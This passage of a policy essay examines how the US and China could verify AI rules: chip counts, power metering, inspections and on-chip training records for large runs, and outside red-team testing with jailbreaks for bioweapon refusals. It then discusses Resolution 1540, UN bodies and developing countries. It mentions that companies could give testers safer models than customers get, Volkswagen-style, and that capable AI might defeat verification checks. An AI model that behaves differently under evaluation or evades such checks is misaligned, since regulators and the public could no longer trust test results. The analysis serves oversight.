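MacCarthy and Schonander are persuasive about the next meeting but less so about guidelines. A short shared list of biological tasks to refuse would place little burden on companies, while separately written rules could leave the gaps that malicious users look for. The two sides do not have to trust each other first. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) attributes the survival of the Track II talks to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

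### Checking a rule on large training runs

The two governments could agree to notify each other before any of their companies starts a training run above a set size. This would be milder than a limit, because the company could go ahead once notice had been given. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement about long-range missile tests. A missing notice would have been obvious then because each country could see the other's launches from space, but a training run is much harder to see.

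Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which Biden's order required reports. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run that reached the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days or 8,000 working for a year. With cooling, the 32,000-chip cluster would draw roughly 45 megawatts.

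**Chip counts** would show who has enough hardware for such a run. Manufacturers would register each chip, owners would report when they sold or moved chips, and inspectors would visit a sample of sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres would be hard to find.

The count would have to be very accurate. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies have computing power for frontier training equal to about 3.6 million H100s, including what they rent abroad. Missing 1% of that would leave out the equivalent of 36,000 H100s, enough for the whole training run. China would also have to declare smuggled chips and Huawei's production, and both countries would have to decide whether to include military computers. Each would learn the other's total computing power, which may be what they most want to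 hide.

**Power measurements** are less intrusive. Epoch AI already estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images and public documents. A meter at the site could reveal more. Chips that train a model together calculate and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall in step. When chips answer customers' questions, their power use follows demand through the day. But operators can smooth out the swings from training with batteries or dummy calculations. A meter can show that a large site is busy, but engineers are still working out how reliably it can show what the site is doing.

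**Inspections** could catch undeclared equipment and false records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous checks at every declared cluster, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell whether the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already monitors some nuclear sites around the clock. A notice rule would not need such strict checks. Neither government has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

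The draft treaty also suggests limiting how quickly data can move between chips. Training a large model normally requires moving huge amounts of data between thousands of chips, while answering a question uses only a few. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore hinder training but hardly affect a model's ability to answer questions. Training methods that need less communication between chips could weaken this check. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described one that matched ordinary training in a small experiment with 500 times less communication.

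**On-chip records** could be the most precise method. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on, and that the developer log its training data and settings. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of the logged training and see whether it produced the same fingerprint. If a secret run used 32,000 of 3.6 million registered chips, checking about 340 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors could not sample chips missing from the register, so the chips would have to be counted first.

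Nvidia's recent chips can already issue a signed report of their identity and the state of their software. A full training record that a rival would trust is still a research project, and repeating the calculations to check it might reveal a developer's methods. In their 2025 survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that engineers had yet to build or stress-test most of the technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists methods that need early research if they are to be ready when governments want them. Its appendix also discusses whether highly capable AI could defeat the checks.

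People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their verification methods, although an engineer who exposed a secret government project in either country could go to prison. O'Hanlon's essay in Chan's collection mentions "societal verification" of what leading scientists do. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. If a group of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing at the same time, analysts in the other country could similarly suspect a secret project.

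Even perfect verification would not fix a badly chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, the developer of Kimi K2.5 would not have had to notify anyone, because training the model took far fewer. A lower threshold would cover more models but would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters.

### Checking a rule on biological weapons requests

The obvious way to check a rule that models must refuse requests for help with biological weapons is to make such requests and see whether the model refuses. Chip counts and power meters are no use here, because a refusal and a dangerous answer consume similar amounts of electricity.

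**Outside testing** of this kind already exists, and SecureBio compared 52 models without needing an agreement between governments. If a model refuses every one of 300 randomly chosen dangerous questions, a tester can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than 1% of similar ones. But attackers look for the unusual question that works, so testers also have to try jailbreaks.

A company might give testers a safer model than it gives customers. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI testers can guard against this by using ordinary accounts and not identifying themselves.

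Testing the other country's models is easier for Americans than for the Chinese. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can download Chinese open-weight models, but Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned companies would presumably keep out a Chinese state institute too. An institute that used a false name would be breaking the company's rules, and its test questions would look like a terrorist's. An official testing account would avoid both problems, but Anthropic would then know which requests were tests and could make sure to refuse them. A respected institute in a third country could buy ordinary accounts and test both countries' models. A cryptographically signed report from the chips running each model could then confirm that the institute had tested the same version that customers used.

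The test questions are also sensitive, because a good set shows which steps in making a weapon are difficult. Each country would probably keep its own set secret and publish only scores, so the other could dismiss a bad score as propaganda. If the two agreed on a sample of less dangerous questions, both could repeat that part of the test.

Refusals mean much less for open-weight models, so testers have to measure what information these models can provide with the refusals removed. Outside testers also have no access to a company's unreleased models. An inspector could check how employees use them and whether the screening software is running, but would see trade secrets and perhaps customers' private conversations.

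| Method | Can detect secret training runs? | Can detect failures to refuse? | What it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Shows who has enough chips | No | National computing power | Partial sales records, no joint count |
| Power measurements | Shows that a large site is busy | No | A site's size and workload | Basic measurements exist; identifying training is research |
| Inspections | Yes, at known sites | Yes, including in unreleased models | Security measures, customers, designs | Routine for nuclear sites, none between rivals for AI |
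| On-chip records | Yes, on registered chips | Can confirm which model is in service | Possibly training methods | Identity reports exist; training records are research |
| Outside testing | Only indirectly, from surprising abilities | Yes, in public models | Test questions and safeguard weaknesses | In use |

The two governments could use existing methods to check a rule on what models open to public use must refuse to do. They could just as easily announce a rule requiring notice of training runs, but for several years each would mostly have to rely on the other's honesty.

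### Why uranium is easier to control than software

Zheng Lefeng, writing in Chan's collection, attributes the success in keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists to three pillars:

1. Strict controls on critical materials and technologies made it hard to acquire them.
2. Export controls and international conventions required every government to regulate the institutions, companies and people on its territory.
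3. The major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists with few places to operate.

Nuclear agreements rely partly on controlling materials, which would not work for software. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a few large plants can make. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can measure how much a country has. A thief who takes uranium leaves the owner with less, but one who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make a thousand more copies.

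Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But only training requires them in large numbers. Three H100s have enough memory to run Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3, and inspectors who could find a cluster of 32,000 chips would not be able to find so few.

Zheng therefore opposes denying access to the technology in general and would focus on preventing its most catastrophic uses. His other two pillars are more promising for AI because governments can regulate developers, cloud companies and DNA suppliers, and most would presumably agree that terrorists must not get help with biological weapons. But he considers US-China cooperation "far from sufficient", because those seeking weaker safety rules could turn to other countries.

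An agreement that bound every AI developer in the United States and China would nevertheless have covered 88% of the notable AI models produced in 2025, wherever their users lived. American institutions produced 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to UN figures in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. To cover models from other countries, Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines first and then promote them in regional and global forums.

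### Resolution 1540 as a model

The UN Security Council has already used a resolution to make every state control private actors. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, shortly after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids states from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such activity by anyone on their territory, and to guard and account for related materials.

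The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duties bind every member state, whether or not it agreed to them. Each government writes its own laws and reports to a committee of the Council. The committee can point out gaps and match countries that need help with others that offer it, but it cannot punish anyone.

A UN Security Council resolution on AI could require each state to make it a crime to use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. It could also require states to make their developers protect the weights of dangerous models and test for biological risks before release. The United States and China could draft it together, as the five permanent members did with much of Resolution 1540. They would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

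Part of this may already be law. Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit people from helping a non-state actor develop a biological weapon. That prohibition would presumably cover a company that knowingly sold such help through a chatbot, but probably not a careless one. The resolution's duty to control materials fits AI less well. It covers technology on treaty or national control lists, but these lists generally don't include model weights, and the United States ended its own export control on weights in November.

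The method has known weaknesses. In 2004 India, Pakistan and other countries objected that 15 governments were making law for everyone else. Many states still lack the staff to enforce the laws they have passed, and a government could satisfy the committee by passing a law it never enforced. An AI resolution would also have to change more often than one about uranium, and each revision could be vetoed.

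Politically, though, a resolution of this kind might suit both countries. It would give the UN the central place that China wants without creating the global regulator that the United States opposes. The United States was also the main promoter of Resolution 1540, which President George W. Bush called for in 2003.

### The UN, Washington and Shanghai

The two governments are far apart on other UN work. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that at the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. It describes the United States as alone in pushing back. In June 2026 the State Department's Jacob Helberg offered other countries "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China wants the UN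 at the centre of AI governance and presents itself as an ally of developing countries.

The American position has some merit. Negotiation among 193 governments is slow, and some of them would like rules that help them censor. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, conceded that agreement among so many members was "almost impossible". China's position also serves its interests, since developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and buy or download many Chinese products.

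Three institutions are now taking shape:

| Institution | Members | Purpose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Summarise evidence on AI every year | Preliminary report in July 2026; first full assessment due in 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Let governments and others discuss AI rules | Met in Geneva in July 2026; meets in New York in May 2027 |
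| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Promote cooperation and governance, with headquarters in Shanghai | Founding agreement signed in July 2026; start date unclear |

The UN's scientific panel on AI reports annually and was meant to work free of government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. Four of the AI panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

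The panel could help the two governments by describing the dangers independently of both, but Washington may not accept its description. Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) notes that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel in the General Assembly in February.

The Global Dialogue is open to every government but makes no binding rules. The United States sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to the Geneva session instead of a senior official. Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York, while the panel's covers three years. Zheng wants both bodies to address misuse by non-state actors, and the New York session may be the only chance to put the subject on the dialogue's agenda.

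The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in 2025, is an unlikely place to check a US-China rule. Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found no major Western democracy among them, and described the organization as a project to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries, separate from the UN's work. Its purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

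The American alternative is Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories focused on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, so countries do not necessarily have to choose between them. The United States and China can still sign the same text when it commits them to very little. In September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about pro-innovation policy and worker training, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

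MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a quieter way to include other countries, in which specialists from national testing bodies would meet regularly and adopt each other's successful methods. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 without China, is an example. Such a network could not impose rules, but it could give a small country a usable test without its government having to side with the United States or China.

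The Global Times commentary criticised Washington, then listed areas where the two countries could cooperate, including incident notification, exchanges on testing frontier models, cybercrime, and human control of nuclear weapons. Bessent has also named most of these, so the two governments agree on many of the subjects and disagree mainly about who else should take part in the talks.

### Developing countries' fear of being shut out

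In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%, The Indian Express reported. Many developing countries therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt, the UN panel warned in a report summarised in WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). A country that cannot inspect a model cannot tell whether its supplier is following a US-China rule.

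These countries fear that the two powers will settle the rules between themselves, and the UN's account of its dialogue supports their complaint. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in how governments regulate it. In the written submissions before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to put building skills and institutions first, while most other groups put safety first. A US-China agreement about biological weapons and stray agents would address safety but not the governments' main request.

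Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said in Geneva that developing countries generally lacked the capacity to assess models, audit their safety and write standards, according to Xinhua's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). He saw open-source AI as a way for them to build systems that fit local needs. A US-China threshold for closing the strongest models could take that option away. Qi Haotian similarly warns in Chan's collection that rules focused on restriction could raise barriers for countries that start late.

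But developing countries also need protection. Qi notes that many of them face more AI-enabled crime and misinformation but have weaker police and regulators, and that a small group could do disproportionate damage. If criminals there run an open-weight model on local servers, their victims may include American and Chinese banks, so Washington and Beijing have a practical reason to help.

Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but many still complain that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. India refused to sign because it thought the treaty permanently divided the world into haves and have-nots.

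An AI bargain could offer access to defensive tools and the means to test models. China made a start in July, when Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). A hospital in Nairobi or Dhaka will benefit from American and Chinese rules only if somebody gives it the repaired software and trains the people who install it.
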